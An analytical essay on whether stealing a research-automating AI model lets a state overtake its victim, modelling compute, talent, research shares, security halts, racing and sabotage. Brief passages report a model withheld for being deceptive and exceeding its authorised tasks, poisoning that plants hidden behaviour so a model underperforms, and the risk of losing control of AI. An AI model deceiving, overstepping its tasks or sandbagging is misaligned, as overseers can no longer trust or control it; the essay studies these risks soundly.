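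Distillation avoids the problem of running an unfamiliar model, because the result is built on the copier's own design. But the copier can distil only models it can query, so if a developer keeps its research-automating model unreleased, outsiders are limited to the older or weaker models that it sells. It is also uncertain how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges and its competitor MiniMax for more than 13 million, yet DeepSeek's models are among the most powerful in China.

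Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that a cycle of distilling and releasing explains the pattern better than independent innovation does. Toner considers several other factors, including real innovation by Chinese researchers, at least as important as distillation. The steady lag doesn't show which view is right, since two developers advancing at the same speed would also stay the same distance apart without any copying.

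### Secrets from several developers

A state that steals from several companies might know more than any of them. Suppose its spies take a research-automating model from one American company and unpublished methods from two others, and give everything to a national project that has secret methods of its own. The model's developer still has the model but doesn't know the other companies' methods or the national project's. The second premise of the symmetric acceleration argument then fails, even if the developer has more chips and better staff.

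This objection is an inference from points people have made separately. Banerjee suspects that thieves take methods along with weights. Mahmood writes that if China nationalised its AI industry, researchers could direct its spies and "shop" for the insights they needed. Toner's remark about real innovation implies that a Chinese project would have something of its own to add. If Andreessen's assumption is true, China would have access to every major American company at once.

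If the two sides are otherwise equally fast, the thief can win only if its extra methods save it more than its handicap of d + h months of the victim's work. With the usual handicap of three months, and counting progress in methods alone, the extra methods would have to make the thief's training about 1.3 times as efficient as the victim's at RAND's historical rate. If the victim's model has tripled the pace of research, the victim makes nine months of progress at the old pace in those three months, and the required advantage rises to about 2.2 times.

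Whether stolen secrets could supply that much depends on how far they overlap. Suppose each of the two other companies has secret methods that triple its training efficiency. If all of these methods were new to the victim and worked together, the thief would gain a factor of nine. If the victim had already found them all, the thief would gain nothing from them. If a third of each company's gain, measured in doublings, were new and compatible, the thief would be about 2.1 times as efficient, just short of what it needs. If half were, it would be three times as efficient and would overtake the victim.

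The overlap is probably large. The companies start from the same published research, and *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* allows for projects rediscovering ideas that others have hoarded. The companies also learn from one another without foreign espionage. Aschenbrenner complained that researchers talk about their work at San Francisco parties, and their listeners presumably include people from competing American companies. Dean mentions that companies can acquire secrets by hiring each other's staff.

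Methods that don't overlap may still fail to combine, because two of them may solve the same problem or one may work only with a particular architecture. The thief's best hope is that simple, general methods are both the easiest to steal and the easiest to transfer. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Automated research probably shortens that time, because the victim's model can rediscover what its competitors know.

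Continuing to steal secrets would help the thief more than a single theft, because secrets from the victim's competitors can take it past the victim's level. Theft alone could therefore put the thief ahead of one company if it kept stealing from several and could combine their methods faster than the victim made progress. That would require lasting access to those companies and a project able to use what the spies found. Outsiders can't tell how likely this is to succeed, because they don't know how much the companies' secrets overlap.

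The victim can use whatever the thief publishes, so only unpublished methods give the thief an advantage. For example, the tools behind LMSYS's fast version of V3 came from DeepSeek, and an American company could have used them just as easily. Dean expects China to share its methods fairly freely while it is well behind, but to become much more secretive once it has stolen the leading model. The victim would then lose this source of ideas at about the time the race became close.

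American companies could remove much of the thief's advantage by sharing their secrets with each other, most thoroughly by merging their projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that a single project might also be easier to protect, because there would be less to defend. A thief that broke in anyway would get everything at once, but would have only its own unpublished methods to add.

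## How computing power and people set research speed

A thief with the victim's model and all its methods may still do research at a different speed, because the two sides rarely have the same computing power or equally good staff. Comparing these resources gives an estimate of s, the thief's research speed relative to the victim's, assuming both sides put the same share of them into research.

### What half the compute does

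A model that automates research needs computing power, or compute, to run copies of itself and to run experiments. The copies work as researchers, proposing ideas, writing code and reading results. The experiments test those ideas, for example by training small models with and without a proposed change.

Economists would write this as speed = F(L, E), where L is research labour, E is the compute for experiments, and F is a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. If AI does all the labour, L depends only on how much compute runs the model. A thief who has half the victim's compute, and splits it between labour and experiments in the same proportion, therefore has half as many AI workers and half as much compute for experiments.

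Under constant returns to scale, half of every input gives half the output, so s is 0.5. This is true however well extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments, because the thief has both in the same proportion as the victim. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to 0, one input is useless without a matching amount of the other, like cars without drivers. When σ is well above 1, plenty of one can largely replace the other. The table gives research speeds at three values of σ, starting from a speed of 1 and with equal weight on labour and experiments.

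| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 1,000 times the labour, same experiments | Half the labour, half the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 266 | 0.5 |

Most of the published debate is about the middle column, because people want to know whether a large increase in AI labour would cause an intelligence explosion. A theft that leaves two developers with the same AI is closer to the last column. A good estimate of each side's total compute would help more in judging such a case than settling that debate would.

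Assuming constant returns may underestimate the research speed of the side with less compute. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that making a team ten times larger does not multiply its hourly output by ten. A thief with half the victim's compute has half as many AI workers, but each one thinks as fast as the victim's. The thief does less work in parallel, and some of the work it loses would have duplicated other work. If speed rises with the square root of resources (an exponent of 0.5), half the compute gives 0.71 of the speed.

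The exponent for automated research is unknown and probably depends on the kind of experiment. Many small tests can run in parallel, and their results can overlap, so running half as many still yields more than half the progress. A test that needs every available chip takes twice as long with half the chips.

Diminishing returns also reduce the advantage of a thief that has more compute than the victim. With twice the compute, s is 2 under constant returns but only 1.41 with an exponent of 0.5. With the three-month handicap from the earlier examples, the thief overtakes the victim only if the race would take the victim more than about ten months, compared with six under constant returns.

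Training the next flagship model also uses compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as a possible bottleneck separate from AI workers, experiments and human labour. Cotra describes a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so a thief with only half the victim's training compute needs methods twice as efficient to produce an equally good model. At the historical rate in the RAND report on algorithmic insights, doubling efficiency takes eight months, or a little under three if research goes three times as fast. This delay happens once and has the same effect as a larger head start for the victim. The thief can avoid part of it by continuing to train the stolen model, since the victim has already done the original run.

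### How far experiments limit research

The debate about substitution still matters when the two sides have labour and experiments in different proportions. Suppose the thief has as many chips as the victim but worse software for running the model, so it can run only 60% as many AI workers. With σ at 1 and equal weights, s falls to 0.77. If experiments are the bottleneck, the worse software slows the thief very little.

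*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's defence of the AI 2027 scenario's view of China, argues that compute tightly limits research speed. In its model, near-superintelligent AIs, each as productive as the best human researchers, make the pool of research talent 1,000 times larger. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the compute for experiments stays the same. If speed rises as a fixed power of labour, the exponent is about 0.47.

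The group adds that AI companies' budgets support its view, since OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. But this budget suggests a much tighter limit. When σ is 1, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget among inputs in proportion to their exponents. Labour's exponent would then be about one-seventh, and 1,000 times the labour would make research only 2.7 times as fast. OpenAI may also use some of its compute to serve customers, so the budget is weak evidence, but it does little to confirm a 25-fold speed-up.

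Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on research compute and wages in frontier AI development. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so AI workers could speed up research a great deal without more chips. Their alternative model assumes that frontier experiments need more compute as models grow. In that model σ is about 0, so extra labour achieves little unless compute grows in proportion. The result depends on whether useful ideas can be tested on small models, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the available data are limited. In a blog post for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions in the whole debate are shakier than most people realise, and recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence.

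METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed has since provided a partial test of whether compute is a bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that a strong bottleneck would have prevented the speed-up, because labour had grown faster than before while compute had not. He therefore rules out the strictest views, but still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, which he always considered more plausible.

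Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the assumption about compute. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli considers such growth extremely likely, because a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more compute to test their ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, experiment compute at twice its usual trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with everything else unchanged. If experiment compute and labour both grew unusually fast, the speed-up is weak evidence about whether labour alone could have produced it. This is a good objection to Davidson's test, though someone with access to Anthropic's unpublished figures might be able to answer it.

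Greenblatt's figure also gives a rough idea of how much extra experiments would help a thief. A thief with twice the victim's experiment compute, and no other advantage, would have an s of about 1.24. With the usual three-month handicap, it would overtake the victim only if the race lasted more than 15 months.

### How much AI speeds up research today

The size of the progress multiplier shows how much of the work AI is doing, and so whether chips or human staff matter more to each side.

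METR measured Anthropic's progress on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz (2026) reports the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Once METR included recent internal models, its central estimate was that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, up from about 1.7 in a slightly earlier estimate. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

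Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress:

1. Better methods are only one source of capability, alongside training compute. To double progress overall, improvement in methods has to go about two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
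3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, the required increase in labour is perhaps tenfold.

In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at a similar 12 times. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli shows why, using a lower figure. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

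OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey about such trades. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply frontier AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, and expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. The result differs from Cotra's figure partly because GPT-5.2, the baseline, already helped with research. The survey also covers a different company, and people may be poor judges of a trade they have never had to make.

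The survey answers can be used to estimate how much a thief gains from a stolen model. If a team works as well with the frontier model and 70% of its compute as it does with GPT-5.2 and all of its compute, then having the better model is equivalent to having about 43% more compute. A thief that already had a model like GPT-5.2 would gain roughly that much. If the team could instead lose 91% of its experiment compute and still work as well, the better model is equivalent to having 11 times as much experiment compute. Which estimate is right affects how much a theft reduces the victim's lead.

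Google DeepMind's recovery is indirect evidence for the lower estimates. Tadepalli had dismissed it as a frontier developer, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because of their better internal models, but its newest Gemini models have largely closed the gap in publicly released models. Tadepalli infers that help from AI is not yet decisive. Google's chips may explain part of the recovery, since the AI Futures Project thinks Google probably has more compute than any other American company.

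OpenAI's pretraining results appear to show a far larger speed-up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

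This slope can change sevenfold without a progress multiplier of seven. One ordinary explanation, from the forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research in a few months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more plausible than this one. Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful for research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

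If gw is right, a thief who took the newest weights would benefit from that backlog once. Neither the thief nor the victim could sustain research at seven times the old rate, because the backlog would run out.

The model can also give different owners different multipliers. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their AIs with 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do, and so achieve much more even with the same AIs. A thief with few chips would therefore get a much smaller multiplier from the weights than the victim does. The opening example, in which the copy triples the rival's speed just as it tripled the company's, depends on the unstated assumption that the rival has enough hardware to use it.

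### When human researchers still count

Current AI is better at carrying out research than at coming up with it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. These are only three research problems, and none shows what a leading company's newest internal model can do, but they suggest that skilled people still make a difference.

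The size of the difference depends on how much labour AI supplies. Suppose the thief has half the victim's compute, human and AI labour add together, labour and experiments matter equally, and σ is 1. The table gives s for two amounts of AI help, one close to Tadepalli's reading of the OpenAI survey and one close to Cotra's estimate for Anthropic.

| Thief's human staff | AI raises the victim's labour 1.3 times | AI raises the victim's labour 10 times |
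|---|---|---|
| As many researchers as the victim | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Four times as many | 1.26 | 0.65 |

With modest help from AI, a thief with half the victim's chips but four times its talent could still be faster. With a tenfold increase in that help, the same thief would be much slower, because most of the labour would then come from chips. The change benefits whichever side has more compute.

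Simple addition may be wrong, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the tasks in a research project as complements, so speed on one task can't fully make up for slowness on another. If AI did everything almost instantly except choose which ideas deserve a large experiment, the number and skill of the people choosing would limit each side's useful labour. A thief with half as many equally skilled people as the developer would then have half the useful labour, even with the same model and chips.

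This makes the last tasks that still need humans unusually important. As AI gets faster at everything else, differences in staff could matter more for a time, then stop mattering once AI can do those tasks too. A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs at roughly the point when it has what Lifland and colleagues call a superhuman AI researcher, which they expect in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A thief who steals a model before that point still needs good researchers, who need time to learn how to work with the model.

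### American and Chinese compute

The AI Futures Project wrote *Why America Wins* for readers who thought AI 2027 had underestimated China. In the scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 despite stealing both weights and methods. The group attributes this gap mainly to compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to change little through 2027.

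A single project can use only part of a country's compute. By the group's estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5–10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. China could gain on the leader by pooling its chips. In the scenario, it puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project while the leading American company grows to 15–20%. The Chinese project would then have between half and two-thirds of the victim's compute, which gives an s of 0.50 to 0.67 under constant returns, or 0.71 to 0.82 with an exponent of 0.5. At those speeds, a thief using the same methods as the victim would never overtake it.

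The more recent *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts China's share of the world's compute at 12%. A national project that again pooled two-thirds of China's compute would have 8% of the world's total. Against a victim with 15–20%, s would be about 0.40 to 0.53 under constant returns.

The conclusion depends on which company is the victim. If the victim had only 5% of the world's compute, the same Chinese project would have 1.6 times as much, and s would be 1.6 under constant returns or 1.26 with an exponent of 0.5. The developer with the best research model may not have the most chips, so a pooled national project could outpace its victim even though its country has a small fraction of America's compute. The company-level shares also date from an earlier stage of a very rapid expansion, so assessing a real case requires current figures for the victim.

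Rented chips could make China's position harder to judge, because a count of the chips in China leaves out any that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. If a Chinese developer rented half of its compute abroad and then lost access to it, its research would slow to half its former speed under constant returns, or to 0.71 of its former speed with an exponent of 0.5.

A thief would probably gain less from rented chips than an ordinary company would. A state that stole an American model would take a large risk by running it in a foreign data centre that American officials could investigate or shut down. The state could still move its other work to rented machines and free domestic chips for the stolen model.

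Talent is the weakest part of the group's case. The group grants, for the sake of argument, that China might have two to four times as much research talent as America, but replies that this "barely even registers" beside a pool 1,000 times larger. That is correct once AI has supplied the larger pool, because if the AIs are equivalent to 1,000 times the human staff, having four times as many humans adds only about 0.3% to total labour. But before AI does most of the work, two to four times the talent would multiply research speed by 1.4 to 1.9, using the exponent implied by the group's 25-fold figure. If the two sides were otherwise equal, that would be enough to overcome a three-month handicap in a race of roughly six to eleven months.

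The group also replies that America recruits talent from the whole world, and that methods leak so readily that neither country can stay far ahead for long. One commenter wondered whether American deportations of foreign researchers would undermine this recruitment. Another was surprised that the scenario left out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. An invasion would threaten the chip supply that America's advantage depends on, but it wouldn't affect the chips already in American data centres, so its effect on research would grow over years.

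### Why a long race could favour China

Huawei can design chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it has relied on TSMC for wafers. China's own manufacturer, SMIC, gets lower yields and worse performance. A recent Huawei system needed about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance. Catching up fully would require extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only ASML, a Dutch company, has managed to build the machines for it. Even so, *Why America Wins* doesn't predict that the American advantage will be permanent.

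The group thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls no better than it has so far. Strict enforcement that also covered manufacturing equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. China can build power stations faster than America, but power is useful only if there are chips to run, and the group expects America to find enough power for its chips through 2028. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

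Even a thief that adds compute quickly takes a long time to overtake the victim. Suppose the thief starts with half the victim's compute and doubles it every two years, while the victim's stays constant. Assume also that research speed is proportional to compute, and that the thief has the usual two-month delay and one-month lag. The thief matches the victim's compute after 24 months, but by then it is well behind in research, and it overtakes the victim only at about month 46. If the victim also adds chips, but the ratio of the thief's compute to the victim's grows just as fast, the thief overtakes sooner because more of the research happens in the later months.

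A race of nearly four years is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. They expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 and give it a 35–65% chance of matching top experts at virtually every task before 2028. On that schedule, new Chinese chip factories would come too late to affect the result, and a thief in China would have to rely mostly on chips it already had or could smuggle in. If Tadepalli is right that the forecasts move too quickly from faster AI research to superintelligence, the more distant targets may be several years away, and the thief's ability to build chips and power stations would matter much more.

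## Whether both sides put the same effort into research

Comparing the two sides' chips and staff gives the right value of s only if both put the same share of them into research. A developer that runs half its chips for customers, or stops work for a month to tighten security, loses part of its advantage. If research speed is proportional to the compute behind it, then

s = (thief's compute × thief's research share) ÷ (victim's compute × victim's research share)

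So a victim that has twice the thief's compute and uses 40% of it for research only matches a thief that uses 80%. The table shows how low the victim's share must fall for this thief to reach higher speeds. The third column assumes diminishing returns with an exponent of 0.5, and the last assumes the usual three-month handicap.

| Thief's relative speed (s) | Victim's research share (proportional returns) | Victim's research share (exponent of 0.5) | Race must exceed |
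|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | Thief never overtakes |
| 1.2 | 33% | 28% | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 27% | 18% | 9 months |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 6 months |

If the two sides have equal compute, every share in the table doubles, so a victim that gives 53% to research faces a thief with s = 1.5 under proportional returns. If the victim has five times the thief's compute, it can cut its research share to 16% before the thief matches it. Research shares therefore matter most when the two sides' total compute is similar. They can also change much faster than total compute, because reassigning chips takes far less time than building a data centre.

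### Customers, pooled chips and skipped tests

Serving customers takes up a minority of a leading developer's compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with an estimated third or less going to serve customers. The research share was about 60% in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from press reports and calls somewhat speculative. The share was higher at two Chinese developers, MiniMax (79%) and Z.ai (95%), in the parts of 2025 that their accounts covered.

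If a thief and its victim had equal total compute, and the thief gave 95% of it to research while the victim gave two-thirds, the thief would be about 1.4 times as fast. It would then win a race that lasted more than about ten months. But Anthropic was spending roughly eleven times as much as Z.ai on research compute, so the difference in shares would do little to reduce Anthropic's advantage. Z.ai's share was also high partly because it had few customers.

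If the victim knew that a thief was close behind, it could turn customers away and use the compute that served them for research. Some of that compute runs in services that cloud companies operate, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that a developer may be unable to move it to research. The documentation estimates this part at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. A company that already gave two-thirds of its compute to research and moved everything else except that tenth would raise research's share to 90%, making its research about 1.35 times as fast if research speed is proportional to compute.

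Anthropic could probably afford to turn customers away for some months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, gives its cash on hand as $131 billion. That would cover more than seven years of compute at the early 2026 rate of spending, though the company's bills will rise steeply because it has commitments of roughly $800 billion. It would still lose revenue and goodwill, so it would need to take the threat seriously before turning customers away.

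A state can also raise its research effort by pooling compute that was previously spread among many companies. Mahmood cites an estimate that Chinese entities together own a fifth as much AI compute as Google. On that estimate, a Chinese project that pooled all of it and used it only for research would match Google's research compute if Google used 20% of its own for research. The comparison is rough, because Google rents some of its chips to other developers, including Anthropic, and the Chinese total leaves out chips that Chinese entities rent abroad.

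The victim's government could also pool compute. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute was outside the leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, while Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million worldwide. An American project that took over even part of the compute outside the leading developers could have several times as much as the victim had on its own. The thief gains from pooling only if its government acts sooner or more thoroughly than the victim's.

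The third possible difference is that a thief might skip safety research and the tests that a careful developer runs before relying on a new model. Company accounts don't separate this work from other research, so there is no good current figure for its size. All else being equal, the thief would have an s of 1.2 if the victim spent a sixth of its research effort on work the thief skipped, and 1.5 if the victim spent a third.

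Skipping checks also has drawbacks for the thief. Suppose checks take up 20% of the victim's effort, so a thief who omits them starts with s = 1.25. If a fifth of the thief's work then turns out to be useless because of an uncaught error, the whole advantage is gone. A single failed training run that delays the thief by a month extends the time needed to catch up from 15 months to 20. A hurried project could miss an error like the software fault that silently corrupted DeepSeek V4's output for more than a week.

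AI workers need checking as well. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the agents that attempted two unpublished research questions settled early on narrow approaches and struggled to abandon those that weren't working. A thief who let thousands of such agents run unsupervised could waste much of its compute on approaches that fail. The victim's tests of the stolen model give the thief only limited protection, because the successors the thief builds will be different models.

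The worst outcome for a careless thief is losing control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider this highly likely if people automate AI research at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. They also expect governments to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A thief that took this risk might reach the target first but gain nothing, because it would no longer control the AI.

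### What a security crackdown costs the victim

A theft can change how fast the victim works. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says protection against a determined state would require measures including data centres with no outside connections, strict vetting of staff, and approval from several people before anyone runs code. He expects the American government to demand these eventually, and thinks a crackdown "from a standing start" would slow research much more than gradual preparation would.

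Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how much a sudden crackdown would slow research, but he uses 10% to illustrate how much ordinary precautions might. If the thief and victim were otherwise equally fast, and the thief had the usual two-month delay and one-month lag, a lasting 10% slowdown would let the thief win only if the target were more than 28 months away at the victim's old pace. That threshold would fall to seven months if a crackdown cut the victim's speed by a third, and to four months if it cut the speed by half.

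A government might instead order the company to stop until its systems were secure. If the victim stops for p months and the thief carries on, the thief arrives first when

p > d + h + T(1/s − 1)

An equally fast thief wins if the halt lasts more than three months, however far away the target is. If the thief is half as fast as the victim and the target is six months away, the halt has to last more than nine months. A temporary slowdown has the same effect as a shorter halt, so six months at half speed delays the victim by three months.

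Security clearances could take researchers away from the victim for longer. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China, and infers that they are probably Chinese nationals. Suppose a new clearance rule excluded all of them, and that labour and experiments matter equally. Losing 38% of equally productive staff would slow research by about 16% if AI multiplies the company's research labour by only 1.3, but by about 2% if AI multiplies it by ten. Strict vetting would therefore slow a developer's research least when its model was most worth stealing, provided that AI could do the missing people's work.

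Tighter security can prevent further thefts, though it can't recover the stolen copy. Whether this is worth halting research for depends on how fast the thief is. If the target is twelve months away and the thief works at half the victim's speed, then without further theft the victim arrives at month 11 and the thief at month 26. If the thief keeps stealing new versions and stays two months behind, the victim's lead at the target is only two months. A three-month halt that ended the leaks would increase that lead to twelve months. Against an equally fast thief, though, the same halt would produce a tie. The victim can most easily withstand a halt when it has a large advantage in compute, which is also when it has the most to lose from further leaks.

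### Whether the theft makes the victim race

Aschenbrenner thought China might win from a level start because it could build more and might be less cautious. He wrote that a 100-gigawatt cluster would be much easier for China to build. That advantage helps little while China is short of advanced chips. Being less cautious could matter immediately, since he expected caution, some of it reasonable and some not, to slow the Americans.

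But the thief gains from being less cautious only while the victim remains cautious. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States would also have to race through the intelligence explosion to avoid Chinese dominance. If it did, both sides would skip the same work and the thief would lose that advantage. His argument still supports strong security, but it is a weaker reason to expect China to win.

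Ryan Greenblatt described a response of this kind in a forum discussion. In his scenario, an AI company with weak security develops a model that makes AI research perhaps ten times as fast, mainly for commercial reasons, and China steals it immediately. The American government secures the company soon afterwards, so later models are not stolen. The government then races to build AI much smarter than humans in order to stay ahead of China, whose research is now much faster. Greenblatt thinks strong security before the theft would have given the United States a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and probably more time before such AI arrived.

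The theft in this scenario leads the victim to put more effort into research. Suppose the victim has twice the thief's compute and raises the share used for research from 40% to 80%, while the thief's share stays at 80%. Then s falls from 1 to 0.5. The victim becomes more likely to finish first, but it uses up time it might have used for safety. The symmetric acceleration argument holds in this case partly because the victim reacts in the way that people who worry about theft most want to avoid.

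Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner differ most on how quickly a government could secure a company. In Greenblatt's scenario, the government does so shortly after the theft and without a long pause. He was a bit sceptical that a pause for security would happen in practice, especially if powerful AI came soon, and thought it would be better to pause later, once the developer had AI capable of transforming the world. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that protecting weights from a state requires new hardware and a very different cluster design, and that developers can't achieve this overnight. If he is right, the government would have to choose between racing with insecure systems and stopping to rebuild them. Greenblatt's scenario is then too favourable to the victim, since further thefts would keep the thief close. Intermediate measures, such as giving far fewer people access to the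 weights, might reduce the problem without a halt.

Either reaction requires the victim to know about the theft. A company that doesn't know will keep serving customers and testing at its normal pace, while the thief may already be racing. A thief that relies on greater effort benefits most from this situation, because the victim could cancel much of the advantage if it knew. A government estimating s after a theft should therefore ask when the victim found out.

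Fear can make the developer race even when the thief has little chance of winning. Another participant in the forum discussion imagined a developer that needs about eight months at full speed to reach superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything. A rival gets the same starting model but has a fifth of the compute, so it needs about 40 months. Neither side knows how long the work will take, and both think the rival could win. Without the theft, the rival would have taken at least a year to build a similar model, so the developer would have felt sure it had about 17 months and could have put more than half its compute into safety.

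On the central figures, the developer could still put half its compute into research after the theft and need only 16 months, compared with 40 for the thief. It races because its estimates are very uncertain. Better information about the thief's compute could therefore help it more than the extra research speed.

A third participant suspected that theft might calm a race by letting states check what their rivals had. Without it, each state might fear that its rival had a decisive model and race harder, much as uncertainty about an enemy's nuclear weapons can drive an arms build-up. Unlike a count of an enemy's warheads, though, a stolen model gives the thief a new means of research as well as information. A stolen copy also shows only what the victim had on one date, so the thief will soon be uncertain again if the victim secures its later models.

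### How far developers slow themselves

Developers sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons even when no theft has occurred. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

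Keeping a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow research, and may even free compute for it. The victim loses speed only if the test results also make it unwilling to use the model as a researcher. In that case, the thief might get research help from a model the victim had set aside. But that model deceives people, so relying on it could waste more of the thief's time than the victim loses through caution.

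Developers are much less willing to slow research on their own. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of several leading companies and Anthropic's chief executive. They wanted the option to buy time, partly to develop security measures, but said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

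Anthropic's filing suggests this pressure is real. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company won't pace its research unless the whole industry does, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves AI. Companies seeking investors have reasons to sound competitive, so the filing isn't a reliable guide to what Anthropic would do in an emergency. Still, it makes a long voluntary halt after a theft look unlikely.

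Pacing by agreement could still change the order of arrival, depending on who takes part and what the agreement limits. If only American companies slow down, the thief gains as it would from a government-ordered halt. If the agreement also covers the thief and slows both sides in proportion, s is unchanged. A ceiling on capability could erase the lead without either side breaking the agreement. If nobody may go beyond a certain level for a year, the leader reaches it first and waits, while the follower uses the year to catch up.

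### Sabotage by either side

A thief can also improve its position by slowing the victim. If sabotage halves the victim's research speed, s doubles, even though the thief's research is no faster. Destroying three months of the victim's work sets it back as much as a three-month halt and cancels the usual handicap. A thief with fewer chips and no better methods could win this way, and the premise that both sides can use their resources equally would no longer hold.

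Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of such attacks could deter states from trying to dominate, and might postpone superintelligence.

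Covert sabotage is a particular problem for the symmetric acceleration argument because the victim may not notice it. Training runs vary unpredictably even without faults, so a company might blame a disappointing model on its own methods and spend weeks looking for the wrong problem. Someone comparing only the two sides' chips and staff would also overestimate the victim's speed.

Sabotage could slow a developer, though how much is uncertain. Mahmood cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters, and warns that a poisoned model might perform below its ability on work that would advance American technology. But planting a hidden behaviour is much easier than slowing a whole research programme for months without anyone finding the cause. Developers keep older models and can compare results with them, which should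 limit the damage from one bad model.

A developer is more vulnerable to attack when much of its compute sits at one site. Epoch AI estimates that one campus held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s for Anthropic at the end of 2025, or around 40% of the company's compute. If research speed is proportional to compute, an attack that closed a site with that share of a company's compute would slow its research to 60% of its former speed. This would raise s by two-thirds until the company found other chips, though an attack on this scale would be hard to hide.

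A thief that plans to keep stealing has a reason not to sabotage the victim's research, because corrupting the victim's next model would also corrupt the copy the thief hopes to take. A visible attack would also prompt the victim to tighten security and might end the thief's access. Sabotage makes more sense once the thief has everything it expects to get, or once its own research has become faster than copying.

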